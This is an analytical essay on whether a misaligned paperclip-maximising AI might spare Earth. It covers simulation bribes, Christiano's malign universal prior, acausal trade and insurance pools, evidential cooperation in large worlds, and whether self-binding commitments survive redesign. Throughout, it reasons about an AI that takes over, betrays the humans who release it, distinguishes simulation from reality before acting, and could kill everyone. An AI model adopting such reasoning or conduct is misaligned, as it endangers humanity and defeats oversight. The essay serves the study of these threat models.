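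Counter-simulations could change the calculation only by rewarding Earth's destruction. In this example, the 10,000 human simulations offer ten planets each, and the AI would have to offer about 1,009 planets in total to match them, after adjusting for how much more often it wins. Matolcsi replied to Bushnaq that running the simulations would take few resources compared with outbidding humanity. Some humans would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, but an AI that valued every planet equally would not give up more than one planet to avoid losing one.

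An older maximiser would also struggle to reward a younger one, because its planets will become paperclips in any case. Giving the younger one a planet would add no paperclips, whereas a planet from humans would. A young maximiser that understood this would not count promises from its older self as an incentive.

The older AI also probably would not run counter-simulations. By the time it could, it would already have decided about Earth, and a CDT agent would not spend resources to influence a decision in its own past. A UDT agent might keep to a plan of running them if the plan helped. But if the older AI is a UDT agent, the younger one probably is too, in which case the number of simulations makes no difference to the younger AI's policy.

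Bushnaq himself doubted that an arms race of simulations would be necessary, because an AI with a good decision theory would consider only humanity's chance of winning and how many paperclips humans would offer. He compared the situation to two people who may fight over a pie. If one would almost certainly win, they might agree in advance to give the other a slice proportional to their small chance of winning. He saw no way to tell whether humanity's slice would be enough for a year of survival or a billion years. One reply was that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should be enough to stop the AI from killing everyone.

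Counter-simulations threaten the scheme more if the AI wants its own survival. Such an AI could take over the universe, simulate its youth many times and give every copy a long life, which would really benefit the copies. Matolcsi hoped that it might instead hand over power to a successor aligned with humans in exchange for guaranteed survival, but he admits that he doesn't know how to reason about the counter-simulation option. He still expects the AI to spare Earth, since it could do so with few resources while following its own plan.

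### Influencing what an AI predicts

Simulators could also influence an AI without offering it anything it wants, by giving it reason to predict something false. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), also by Matolcsi, gives an example. Humanity has built an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions and always tries to predict accurately. Hostile aliens are demanding territory. The humans ask the Oracle whether their president would be satisfied with the outcome ten years later if they went to war, and then ask the same about giving in.

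By ordinary calculation, the humans would win and be glad they had fought. But the Oracle reflects that a civilisation could, with little computing power, simulate an Oracle at the moment of an important decision and leave out the rest of the world. For every real Oracle, there might be millions of simulated ones. It concludes that the purpose of these simulations is to influence real Oracles that reason in exactly this way.

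The Oracle next estimates that such civilisations' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. These civilisations would therefore arrange for the simulated president to be satisfied after giving in and dissatisfied after a war. Since the Oracle thinks it is probably in one of their simulations, it predicts that giving in will turn out better. The humans, who are in base reality, follow its advice and lose their territory.

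Matolcsi identifies two mistakes. The first is that the humans rely on an AI whose probabilities differ from theirs. A farmer living on the border can reason that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to fool an Oracle. The Oracle ignores this, because it doubts that the farmer exists.

He considers the second mistake more serious. The humans asked which answer was probable without considering how much each possibility mattered. A decision in base reality may affect large parts of the universe, but the same decision in a short simulation affects almost nothing. Suppose the Oracle is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and the decision matters a million times more in base reality. The base-reality case then outweighs the simulated one by about 10,000 to one, so an adviser that maximised expected value would answer as though it were in base reality.

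The paperclip maximiser already weighs possibilities by how many paperclips are at stake, so many simulations that each take little compute would not mislead it in this way. Matolcsi's original offer avoids the problem in a different way, because the planets offered are outside the simulation and count in full.

### The universal prior

Matolcsi was simplifying an argument that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published in 2016. Christiano's version concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which is a mathematical ideal of reasoning from evidence. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. If *x* is the string of bits observed so far, the weight of *x* is

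*M*(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−length of program</sup>,

where the sum covers all programs whose output begins with *x*. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of this weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next. A program that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The time that a program takes to run makes no difference.

The shortest program that produces a given string may take a strange route. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which sets out Christiano's argument in detail, imagines a programming language in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to type one command that switches to an ordinary language, and then write the rest in that. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what an AI will see next might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are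 simulating the AI. The argument goes like this:

1. A short program can describe an entire universe with simple laws. Since running time is free, the program can continue until intelligent life evolves and spreads.
2. Some of these beings work out that their universe has a short description. They realise that what happens there affects the predictions of anyone, anywhere, who uses the universal prior.
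3. They look for important decisions that someone will base on such predictions, and simulate the world of the person or AI making the decision.
4. They arrange for some simple feature of their universe, such as the state of one location at regular intervals, to match what the decision-maker has observed so far. A program that describes their universe and reads off that feature is then one of the programs that fit the evidence.
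5. When the important decision arrives, they change the signal so that the prediction favours the choice they want.

For step 5 to work, the simulators' program has to be about as short as the honest one, which describes the decision-maker's own universe and where in it the observations come from. Specifying that location adds a lot to the honest program's length, because it has to pick out one camera or one brain from an entire universe, and in the plainest version it gives no priority to places where someone is making a decision. The simulators' program can leave this information out because the inhabitants of the universe it describes find the important decisions themselves.

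Xu's figures are very rough. He estimates that about 16 bytes could be enough to describe Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule), a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading off a signal. Allowing for error, he puts the range at 10 to 1,000 bytes. But he thinks it would take about a million bytes to specify that someone is making an important decision with one particular version of the prior. The simulators might concentrate on the one universe in a million, or in a billion, whose version of the prior favours them, and on the one decision in a thousand that matters most. Doing both would give them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, a factor of a billion to a trillion.

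Xu considers the objection that a program that predicts honestly at first and then starts to cheat must be longer than one that stays honest. He replies that nobody has to write the cheating into the program. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the inhabitants decide to cheat.

He also considers a version of the many-gods objection, that simulators with different aims would cancel one another out. He replies that weight falls so steeply with the length of a universe's description that one simple universe may dominate, and that beings with different values would often care about different decisions. If simulators in a hundred equally simple universes did compete over one decision, those in each universe could try to influence it with a probability of 1%, so they would rarely interfere with one another.

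Matolcsi thinks the universal prior is not essential to the argument. It provides the measure needed to compare real Oracles with simulated ones in an infinite universe, but he sees his argument and Christiano's as otherwise the same. Matolcsi's simulators gain influence by running many simulations, while Christiano's could gain it by running just one in a place that is easy to describe.

### Whether the simulators could do the calculation

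No computer program can calculate the universal prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs run forever. The simulators are themselves inside a program, so they can't calculate it either, and the people they simulate can use only a practical approximation. Critics of Christiano's argument have objected that the simulators could influence the ideal prior but would have little influence over these approximations. A practical method favours programs that give answers quickly, and a program that has to evolve a civilisation and wait for it to simulate other worlds is extremely slow.

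The simulators also face a problem of self-reference. To predict how a decision-maker will weigh their universe, they may have to simulate someone who is simulating them. Each simulation runs more slowly than the world outside it, so by the time the inner copy reaches the important moment, the simulators may already have sent the signal they were trying to choose.

These are good objections to a plan that requires exact simulation, but the simulators could use shortcuts. People often work out how to impress a committee without reproducing its members' reasoning in full. The strength of the objections therefore depends on how much easier it is to understand a reasoner well enough to influence it than to carry out all of its reasoning. Nobody seems to have calculated this for any realistic method.

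In the comments on a later essay, one person proposed considering only programs below a certain length and running time. The method's total prediction error would still be bounded relative to that of any program in the set. Another commenter replied that a time limit would also exclude programs that simulate our own universe in full, because they would run far too slowly. The method would then have to rely on efficient shortcuts, and the best shortcut might be a predictor with goals of its own. A time limit might therefore exclude the distant simulators but leave the risk that a predictor inside the method gains trust through accurate predictions and later abuses it.

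### Error or correct reasoning

That essay was Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth had been sceptical because he thought the universal prior handled evidence properly. He reasoned that if it assigned a high probability to being in a simulation whose operators might interfere, perhaps we should too. An AI that took the simulators into account would then be right about its situation, and the simulators would not be attacking anyone's beliefs.

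Several conversations at a conference partly changed his mind. Someone using the universal prior treats observations as a string of data from outside and does not start out expecting to be a physical thing running on a computer. Under the prior, the data could as easily come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so their coming from a reasoning machine's sensors is a surprising coincidence that takes many bits to describe. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would readily explain this coincidence, which makes such simulators more probable.

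We aren't surprised to find a reasoner wherever someone is reasoning, so this seems to be a flaw in the prior. Wyeth compares it to an argument for God: you were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and cares about you in particular, and you should try to please him. Wyeth had expected the universal prior to give such an argument little weight because it is needlessly complicated, but he now believes the prior might give it more weight than we should.

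Dai had tried to persuade him with a comparison that doesn't depend on this flaw. In it, the simulators' universe has the same laws of physics as the decision-maker's but began differently, and the simulators build a trillion physical copies of the decision-maker's planet. As with Matolcsi's physical planets, the description of a copy is about as long as the description of the original, so together the copies outweigh the original by a trillion to one. Dai acknowledges that this requires civilisations like the decision-maker's to become simulators fairly often.

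Wyeth still doubts that the universal prior would cause trouble in practice. For that to happen, the simulators' universe would have to be simple, evolve life fairly early, and contain enough computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about worlds they will never visit, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they may have to coordinate with other simulators whose behaviour they can't calculate. The simulators' hypothesis also has to specify when they will interfere. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so each important one that passes without interference is evidence against the hypothesis, though this evidence may accumulate very slowly.

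One commenter on his essay thought that a better decision theory might solve the problem, because such simulators would have no reason to simulate an agent that would never do what they wanted. Another replied that an agent has to use its beliefs to work out what situation it is in, and if its prior is at fault, those beliefs are already wrong. To the agent, a belief that simulators have planted seems like any other belief about the world. This reply is strong when the fault lies in the prior, but weaker when the agent correctly believes that the simulators exist and has to decide how to respond to them.

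Whether the maximiser is making an error depends on where its probability comes from. If it has good reason to believe that civilisations like ours sometimes solve alignment, that some of their members want to save people elsewhere, and that they can build convincing copies of its world, then it spares Earth for much the same reason that an employee works for wages. But if the probability depends on which programming language it used to measure length, or on surprise at being a reasoner at all, then it is giving weight to simulators that stand out only because of how it did the calculation.

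A maximiser that took universes unlike ours seriously might see little reason to spare Earth or to destroy it. Beings whose universe is a grid of cells, for example, have no obvious interest in whether one planet of humans survives, and would care more about what the AI did with everything else. According to Matolcsi, all possible simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that estimates the whole range of their values and then serves them. If a maximiser accepted that argument, Earth's survival would depend on what share of those simulators wanted it, and on whether the others needed the planet for something else.

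## What an AI would need to know about distant agents

A maximiser that is certain it isn't in a simulation can still trade with a civilisation it will never meet. No message passes between them, so everything it knows about the other side is inference. Before it gives up a planet, it has to believe that:

1. civilisations that could trade with it exist, and carry enough weight compared with AIs like itself;
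2. some of them care whether Earth survives;
3. they can pay in something it wants, and know what that is;
4. whether they pay depends on what it does, which is the sensitivity condition.

In the earlier trade formula, the first three beliefs determine *e*, the probability that such a civilisation exists, and the fourth affects *a*, the accuracy of its prediction. If the offer is ten planets and the accuracy is 90%, *e* has to exceed one in eight for the trade to be worthwhile. Moderate doubt about each of the first three beliefs is enough to remove the reason to trade. If the maximiser gives the first even odds, and gives each of the next two even odds if the earlier ones are true, *e* is exactly one in eight and it has no reason to prefer either option. If the offer were a hundred planets, *e* would only have to exceed one in eighty.

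### Whether the partners exist

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) starts from the premise that the universe is probably very large or infinite and contains vast numbers of civilisations that can never affect one another. The maximiser could look to cosmology for evidence of this. The existence of its own makers is weaker evidence, because it would have found that they existed however rare such beings were. But it can learn from them what one AI-building civilisation is like, including how close that civilisation came to building a different AI.

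Even if there are many partners, they have to be rich enough to pay for all the worlds that were lost. Soares doubts that humans in other branches of the universe could do this. In a comment quoted in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he supposes that humanity is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory. Each coincidence halves the weight of the surviving branches, which leaves them with

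2<sup>−75</sup> ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup>,

or about one part in 38 sextillion. He concludes that the survivors would struggle to buy the losers a single star, even if they paid with everything they had.

If each branch has 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach, the survivors' wealth comes to about a quarter of a star per lost branch. With 10<sup>24</sup> stars, a figure Soares has also used, it comes to about 26 stars. The maximiser is giving up only one planet, and because the Sun has about 333,000 times the mass of the Earth, even a quarter of a star is nearly 90,000 Earths. If the maximiser can make paperclips from any matter, the survivors could offer ten planets for one by spending about a hundredth of a percent of what they own. Their wealth per lost branch falls quickly as the number of coincidences rises, and at 92 it would be less than one planet.

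Soares uses 75 as the rough threshold past which trade could no longer secure a star, not as an estimate. He guesses that the branches in which the same people survive have far less weight than this threshold requires.

Matolcsi replies that the calculation could start 200 years ago instead of today, since he only needs a civilisation similar enough to ours that his making the proposal is evidence that someone there would make it too. Soares agrees that an earlier start improves the odds, perhaps drastically. Over decades, quantum events change which people are born, so the survivors would include Earths where different people were born and handled AI much better.

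He thinks this creates another problem, because the further back the branches separated, the more survivors there are, but the less they have in common with us and the more lost worlds they have to care about. If one branch in a billion survives and the survivors use a millionth of their resources for rescue, each lost branch gets about 10<sup>−15</sup> of a universe, or ten million stars. That would be plenty if the survivors could tell which worlds had really been lost. If they also spread those resources over worlds that only seem possible, each real one gets much less.

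### The insurance reply

Nobody knows in advance whether their civilisation will succeed, so Matolcsi expects people to hedge, including the eventual winners. Other participants in his exchange with Soares developed this into the idea of an insurance pool. Civilisations equally worried about AI would each agree that, if they succeed, they will compensate the AIs that defeated the others for sparing the losers.

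This insurance would take only a tiny share of a successful civilisation's resources. If one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, there are 999 failures for each success. Giving ten planets to each civilisation that fails would take about 10,000 planets, and the successful one has the mass of more than 10<sup>27</sup> planets available.

Soares answers that nobody would form a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. If our civilisation is visibly failing, a competent one has no reason to share our risk. One commenter replies that the man would have been welcome in the pool at age ten, before he started smoking. The agreement has to rest on what the members could have believed before they learned how competent they were.

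Soares thinks that condition is like a contract that becomes void if you read the small print. A competent civilisation might also have better ways to insure itself, for example by giving resources to the AI that rogues in its own history nearly built, whose goals it could work out in detail. But it could take out both kinds of insurance if our premium is as small as the figures suggest, and it might want both if it cares about strangers.

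He also suspects that the failures are highly correlated. Alignment may be too hard for any civilisation like ours, in which case the pool has no winners. This possibility lowers the maximiser's *e* but doesn't necessarily remove its reason to trade. Suppose it gives probability *h* to there being enough winners to cover the losers, and is sure that any winners would give *R* planets for each world spared. By the same formula, *h* must be above one in eight when *R* is 10, but only above one in 800 when *R* is 1,000. The correlation therefore removes the reason to trade only if the maximiser is nearly certain that everyone failed, or if the winners refuse to raise their offer.

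### Whether they care about Earth

Most uses of a distant civilisation's resources have nothing to do with us. In *Implications of ECL* (evidential cooperation in large worlds), Finnveden points out that a distant civilisation would have to prefer preserving civilisations like ours to anything else it could do with the same resources. Let *v* be the number of its own planets that a civilisation would give up to have Earth spared. For a total utilitarian civilisation, which could settle its own planets instead of filling them with paperclips, *v* may be no more than about one. Soares similarly argues that friendly distant agents in general will do most of their good where it takes few resources, in universes that a friendly AI already controls.

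A high *v* requires attachment to people who are already alive. The maximiser can see this attachment in its own makers, some of whom have promised planets for it. It could also reason from evolution. Animals whose young need years of care usually become attached to particular individuals, and species able to build AI may well have had long childhoods. This makes it likely that aliens love their own families, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up resources for ours.

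Aliens might also care about us in ways that don't require Earth to survive. Finnveden suggests that many more civilisations may share our concern about suffering than our idea of a good future. If ten times as many share it, and their choices correlate half as strongly with ours, cooperation gives five times as much reason to reduce suffering as to promote that future. A maximiser that acted on the most common concerns might therefore kill everyone painlessly and expect most of its partners to be satisfied.

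The AI might also scan people's brains, use the planet, and keep the scans in case it later met aliens who would buy them. Soares thinks such a sale would be a simpler hope for humanity than trade across universes. Matolcsi would pay ten planets if the AI left people physically alive, but two if it killed everyone and ran their minds in a virtual world. If both payments were equally certain, sparing Earth would earn the AI a net nine planets and scanning would earn it about two, so it would still gain more by sparing Earth if buyers were like him.

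A powerful AI could go beyond such general reasoning by simulating how planets evolve, which species build AI and what the agents that prevail want. It would learn about general tendencies this way, without observing any particular partner. The simulations would be most informative about civilisations like its makers', because it has the best starting data for those, and less informative about values that depend on historical accidents.

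### Whether they know what to pay with

The survivors of a distant branch don't know which AI defeated their relatives. Soares remarks that one losing world may have produced an AI that wants paperclips and another may have produced one that wants giant gold obelisks, so the survivors have many AIs to deal with besides the paperclip maximiser.

Matolcsi answers that they could simulate how AIs come about and sample the results. Each AI could then expect its goal's share of the planets given away to be about the same as its share of the lost worlds. Suppose 500 of every thousand branches win and 500 lose, and the AIs in the losing branches divide evenly among a hundred goals. Each winner spends a tenth of a planet on each goal. Five branches contain paperclip maximisers, which together give up five planets by sparing their Earths. The 500 winners together make 50 planets' worth of paperclips.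 The maximisers get ten planets for each one they give up, the same ratio as if every AI wanted paperclips.

If the winners can't distinguish the hundred real goals from 9,900 others that seemed equally likely, they divide the same resources among a hundred times as many goals. The maximisers then get half a planet in total for giving up five. Each yes-or-no question about an AI's goal that the winners can't answer halves what that AI receives, so an offer of ten planets for one is still worth accepting with three such questions unanswered, but not with four.

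Soares thinks the winners could be left with 50 unanswered questions, or even 1,000. Fifty would divide the payment by about 10<sup>15</sup>. He compares the task to studying a gas that started compressed in one corner of a box and has long since spread. Although it is easy to write down a plausible arrangement of the molecules, it is very hard to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

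Most of these questions may not matter, though. The winners don't need to know the names of an AI's makers or the position of every molecule on its planet to make paperclips. Soares himself conceded a similar point in the exchange about simulations. The uncertainty that matters for trade is about what the AI wants and how it decides. If training tends to produce a modest number of goals, sampling should work. But if an accident late in training leaves an AI wanting one exact molecular shape, the winners could sample for a very long time without making it.

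Matolcsi worries he has made a mistake here, because acausal reasoning is hard to get right, and says that if so, he would rely on simulations instead. Operators with direct access to the AI can find out what it wants before they compensate it.

### Sensitivity and the rock

Soares illustrates the sensitivity condition with a prisoner's dilemma against a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating with the rock earns $1,000,000 and defecting earns $1,001,000. An FDT agent defects because the word on the rock, unlike a twin's choice, does not depend on what the agent's decision function returns.

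He allows an exception. Suppose a tenth of the agent's opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. An agent that exploits rocks gets $1,001,000 from one opponent in ten and $1,000 from each of the others, an average of $101,000. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets $1,000,000 from each opponent. With these payoffs, exploiting rocks earns more only if more than 99.9% of opponents are rocks.

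Soares doubts that many agents punish others for taking advantage of rocks, and he weighs these punishers by their wealth, not their number. In his main example, the rocks are humans who control an AI's release and hope that it will give them half the universe in return. To make mercy worthwhile for the AI, the punishers would have to withhold more than half the universe from it. To save a single planet, they would only have to withhold slightly more than a planet's worth of paperclips, but agents that gain nothing from Earth's survival have no obvious motive to withhold even that much.

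People who release an AI are like the rock if they would have made the same decision whether or not the AI was going to repay them. They might look at code they only partly understand, guess that there is a 50% chance of repayment, and decide that this is better than waiting for a rival's AI. An AI that intends to betray them would look the same to them, so they would release it too, and it would keep everything.

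Suppose the humans want only one star system, which Soares's imagined opponent puts at about 10<sup>−24</sup> of the reachable universe. Let *δ* be the amount by which the AI's willingness to hand it over later raised its chance of release. If release is worth the whole universe to the AI, it should hand over the star system whenever *δ* is greater than 10<sup>−24</sup>. Soares believes that a superintelligence could become confident enough that *δ* was smaller than that. It could scan the humans' brains and see from the records that they never examined the relevant part of its mind. He compares the evidence required to about 75 coin tosses, though the number is nearer 80, since 2<sup>80</sup> is about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

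Eighty tosses are this informative only if they are independent, but the AI's pieces of evidence might all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that its way of interpreting human decisions is fundamentally mistaken. More brain scans interpreted in the same way can't reduce that chance, which is 10<sup>15</sup> times the threshold.

This remaining doubt doesn't automatically favour the humans. If the AI has misunderstood them, its future conduct might have affected their decision in the opposite way. In a race between companies, for example, they might have been more willing to release an AI whose ruthlessness made it look useful. Since *δ* is the net effect, it could just as well be negative, in which case the AI should keep the star. Soares's figure is therefore hard to justify as a level of confidence, but rejecting it doesn't establish that the AI would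 give up the star, because that choice depends on the sign of *δ*, a tiny quantity that nobody knows how to estimate.

The maximiser can turn down a distant civilisation with far less confidence than this. The threshold is so low in Soares's example because the AI gives up a star and receives a universe. If a civilisation offers ten planets for one, the maximiser gains by accepting only if its choice raises the civilisation's chance of handing them over by more than ten percentage points, even if it has no other doubts about the civilisation.

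If a civilisation wants Earths spared, any paperclips it makes regardless of what AIs do are wasted, so a competent one will try to make them only for AIs that spare their Earths. This motive is some evidence that its paperclip-making does depend on what AIs do. A civilisation that makes paperclips out of general goodwill towards AIs would make them whatever an AI did, so it gives the AI no reason to spare Earth. The civilisation must also be able to predict the AI, and the failure of the AI's makers to do so is little evidence that a distant civilisation would fail too. Soares notes that an AI could add a few obscure parts to its mind that would baffle humans but that an alien superintelligence would understand at once. In worlds where alignment succeeds, the predictor would also be a superintelligence, though an aligned one.

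### Cooperation by correlation

Two agents can also cooperate when neither predicts the other. In 2017 Oesterheld proposed multiverse-wide superrationality, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Douglas Hofstadter had used the word "superrationality" in 1983 for cooperation between people who expect one another to reason alike. Under Oesterheld's proposal, an agent with many counterparts who think as it does but want different things should give weight to their goals, because doing so is evidence that they give weight to its goals. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* states this as a policy of benefiting the values of others who follow the policy whenever you can do that more efficiently than you can benefit your own values.

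Here the sensitivity condition requires that one agent's choice be evidence about the other's. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, measures this with a difference between two probabilities. In the maximiser's case, it is

*d* = P(the other pays, if I spare Earth) − P(the other pays, if I don't).

Suppose that the only other agent is a distant guardian, a civilisation that would give up *v* planets to have Earth spared. Each side has to decide, without predicting the other, whether to carry out its half of a deal in which the maximiser spares Earth and the guardian turns *k* planets into paperclips. Let *d*<sub>M</sub> be the maximiser's estimate of how far its choice is evidence about the guardian's, and *d*<sub>G</sub> the guardian's estimate of the reverse. If both follow EDT, then

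- the maximiser spares Earth if *d*<sub>M</sub> × *k* > 1;
- the guardian pays if *d*<sub>G</sub> × *v* > *k*.

Some price satisfies both of them only if *d*<sub>M</sub> × *d*<sub>G</sub> × *v* is greater than one.

| *d*<sub>M</sub> | *d*<sub>G</sub> | *v* | The maximiser needs *k* above | The guardian needs *k* below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 5 | Deal |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 3.3 | 3 | No deal |
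| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | No deal |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 | 1 | No deal |

Because correlation enters twice, a modest fall in it greatly weakens the case for a deal. With *v* at 10 and the two estimates equal, both have to be above about 0.32. The third row has the same correlation as the first, but the guardian now cares too little about Earth to accept the terms. In the last row, the maximiser would accept almost any reasonable offer, but the guardian sees too little connection between the two choices to make one.

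Even when a deal is possible, the parties have to settle on the same terms without discussing them. Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem and suggests that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. In the first row, the maximiser's expected gain is 0.5*k* − 1 and the guardian's is 5 − *k*, so the product is largest when *k* is 3.5. The maximiser then gains 0.75 planets and the guardian gains 1.5. Oesterheld had suggested that all cooperators maximise one impartially weighted sum of everyone's goals. Treutlein proves that they must all maximise the same weighted sum, or else someone could gain without anyone else losing. But he argues against setting the weights by putting everyone's goals on a common scale, because this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without cooperating.

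### Many agents of each kind

A large universe would contain many paperclip maximisers, and if ours spares its Earth, that is evidence that the rest do as well. In Treutlein's model, agents come in types, defined by what they want and the situation they are in. Let *p*(*t′* | *t*) be the probability that an agent of type *t* assigns to any other agent's being of type *t′*. Compromise benefits type *t* if

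Σ *p*(*t′* | *t*) × *G*(*t′*) ≥ *p*(*t* | *t*) × *L*.

The sum runs over the other types. *G*(*t′*) is what an agent of type *t′* contributes to *t*'s goal by compromising, and *L* is what an agent of type *t* loses by compromising. The formula assumes that an agent's total value is the sum of what each agent contributes, which suits a goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If the maximiser thinks 90% of other agents are maximisers like itself and 10% are guardians, each guardian has to contribute at least nine times what each maximiser gives up.

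Treutlein also examines agents with diminishing returns, who would rather have a little of their goal achieved in many places than a lot in one. Suppose there are two symmetrical types of agent, and the value of resources to each goal grows with the square root of the amount. If each type thinks half of the other agents are of the opposite type, the best compromise makes both 41% better off. The gain falls to 5% if each thinks a quarter are, and to 0.6% if each thinks a tenth are. Treutlein, following Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease" because agents who are less confident that the other type exists both invest less in its goal and expect less back. If value grows with the logarithm of resources instead, the gains shrink more slowly. A maximiser that values every paperclip equally has no diminishing returns of its own, so all the gains have to come from how much its partners want Earth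 to survive.

The inequality above is based on the assumption that an agent's choice is as much evidence about other types as about its own. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts this because he thinks agents may correlate much more strongly with those who share their values, at least if they are humans or early AIs, and probably if they are advanced superintelligences too. If so, when the maximiser spares Earth, it learns that other maximisers are also giving up planets, but very little about whether anyone is giving them anything in return.

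Finnveden considers whether your choices are evidence about the choices of people with different moral views. The argument for cooperating is much the same whatever you value, which suggests that accepting it is evidence about everyone who considers it. But your decision may mainly be evidence about people very like you, and shared values may be an important part of that likeness. He guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people who share his. He expects a weaker link between humans and misaligned AIs, whose minds probably differ more from ours than evolved aliens' minds do.

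If the maximiser and the guardian both set *d* at 0.1, the guardian would have to value Earth at more than a hundred of its own planets. Some people would give up that many planets for Earth, but very little evidence supports the estimate of 0.1. The maximiser can't test it, since it never sees what the guardian does. The survivors of another human branch would also rely on an aligned AI to make the decision, and it is a further guess whether two superintelligences with different goals correlate better than a human and an AI.

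The mathematics also doesn't determine which deal agents will make. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, a joint pattern of belief in which every act an agent might take has the highest conditional expected value available to that agent. He shows that any outcome that is better for everyone than the ordinary Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. Deals that spare Earth can qualify, and so can many that leave Earth out. Some agents may also do better by forming a smaller group. If the maximiser had more to gain from a bargain with other powerful AIs than from one that included guardians, it would have to work out which group the others would join.

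### When influence runs in one direction

An agent might have no evidential influence over the agents it could help. Finnveden describes three EDT agents, Alice, Bob and Carol, each of whom can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob thinks his is evidence about Carol's, and Carol thinks hers is evidence about Alice's. In each case *d* is 0.5, and it is zero in the other direction. If Alice sends money to Bob, this suggests Bob is sending money to Carol, which doesn't help Alice. If she sends it to Carol, this suggests Bob is sending money to Alice, so her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents. Each agent therefore helps the one that can influence it and gets help from the one it can influence.

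So a maximiser could have reason to spare Earth for a guardian even if its choice gave it no evidence about that guardian. The guardian would have to see its own choice as evidence about the maximiser's. The circle would also need at least one more member, such as a staple maker, and the maximiser's choice would have to be evidence about the staple maker's. The staple maker would make paperclips for the maximiser, and the guardian would make staples for the staple maker.

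This changes what the maximiser should try to find out. In a second version of Finnveden's example, Alice doesn't know which of these links are real. Each is equally likely to be complete or absent, and checking one costs 10 cents. If she checks whether she can influence Bob, and pays Carol only if she can, then Bob, reasoning in parallel, pays her only if he can influence Carol, and her expected gain falls to 15 cents. If she instead checks whether Carol can influence her, and pays only if so, Bob pays her whenever she can influence him. Her expected gain then rises to 90 cents, because she saves half of her payments and loses none of the return.

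The maximiser would therefore want to know which distant agents treat their own choices as evidence about AIs like itself. It could investigate this by studying how such agents tend to reason, as long as it didn't learn what they had decided.

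## Whether the reasoning survives further learning

A maximiser that spares Earth today can reconsider later, and it only has to change its mind once, because destroying Earth is permanent. It may leave the planet alone at first because it could well be in a simulation, or because distant guardians probably exist. A century later, its probes may have settled so many stars that nobody could plausibly be simulating them all, or it may have worked out that no civilisation like its makers' ever solved alignment. It would then have no reason to forgo the paperclips it could make from Earth.

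### Binding before finding out

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi tries to prevent this by requiring the AI to commit before it investigates where it is. If the AI investigates first, it loses the ten planets.

A maximiser normally has nothing to lose by learning more, so it needs a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose it gives equal probability to a rewarding simulation and to base reality. Its expected gains are:

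- bind itself first: ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 planets
- investigate first and forfeit the reward: 0
- investigate first, with operators who would pay anyway: ½ × 10 = 5 planets

With lenient operators, the AI would spare Earth only after confirming that it was in a simulation, which would save it half a planet on average. But then people in base reality would get no protection, so the operators have to penalise testing. With that penalty, an AI that tested would give up five planets on average for information worth half a planet. In general, the information is worth *q* × *C*, and getting it forfeits *p* × *R*. The AI therefore prefers not to test whenever *p* × *R* > *q* × *C*, which is the same condition that made sparing Earth worthwhile before testing was an option.

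The AI needs to be uncertain about whether it is in base reality only until it has bound itself. If it later discovers that it is, its code will still make it protect Earth, provided it rewrote itself well enough. Matolcsi concedes in a note that making a lasting change to its own goals would basically require the AI to solve alignment, which its makers failed to do. It has to ensure that successors far cleverer than itself keep a promise that no longer serves their goal. He would let the AI take as long as it needs, and he expects it to lose little by the delay, since it ought to solve alignment anyway before building anything smarter.

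That answer removes the deadline, but it still requires an AI capable enough to constrain minds well beyond its own, yet too limited to work out what its surroundings really are. During years of research into how minds work, the AI might learn where it is before it finished.

Small chances of failure also add up over many redesigns. If the AI redesigns itself a thousand times and each redesign has a 99.9% chance of preserving the commitment, the chance that the commitment survives them all is about 37%. Raising that above 90% requires each redesign to be about 99.99% reliable. In a simulation, the operators' own superintelligence checks the work, but nobody checks it in base reality, where a successor that still wants paperclips has a strong motive to interpret the commitment narrowly. The young AI has good reason to do the job honestly, because it may be the one being inspected, but it could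 still fail for lack of skill.

Theorists have made some progress on when such constraints last. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which an agent's properties "tile", meaning that they carry over from one version of the agent to the next. Earlier work on agents that act only on what they can prove was limited by Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent proof system can't establish that everything it proves is true. Such an agent therefore can't fully trust a successor that uses the same axioms. Stuart Armstrong noticed that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, but he didn't show that their properties persist. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of UDT. An AI produced by training would need similar results for its own network, which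 would be much harder to get because nobody designed that network line by line.

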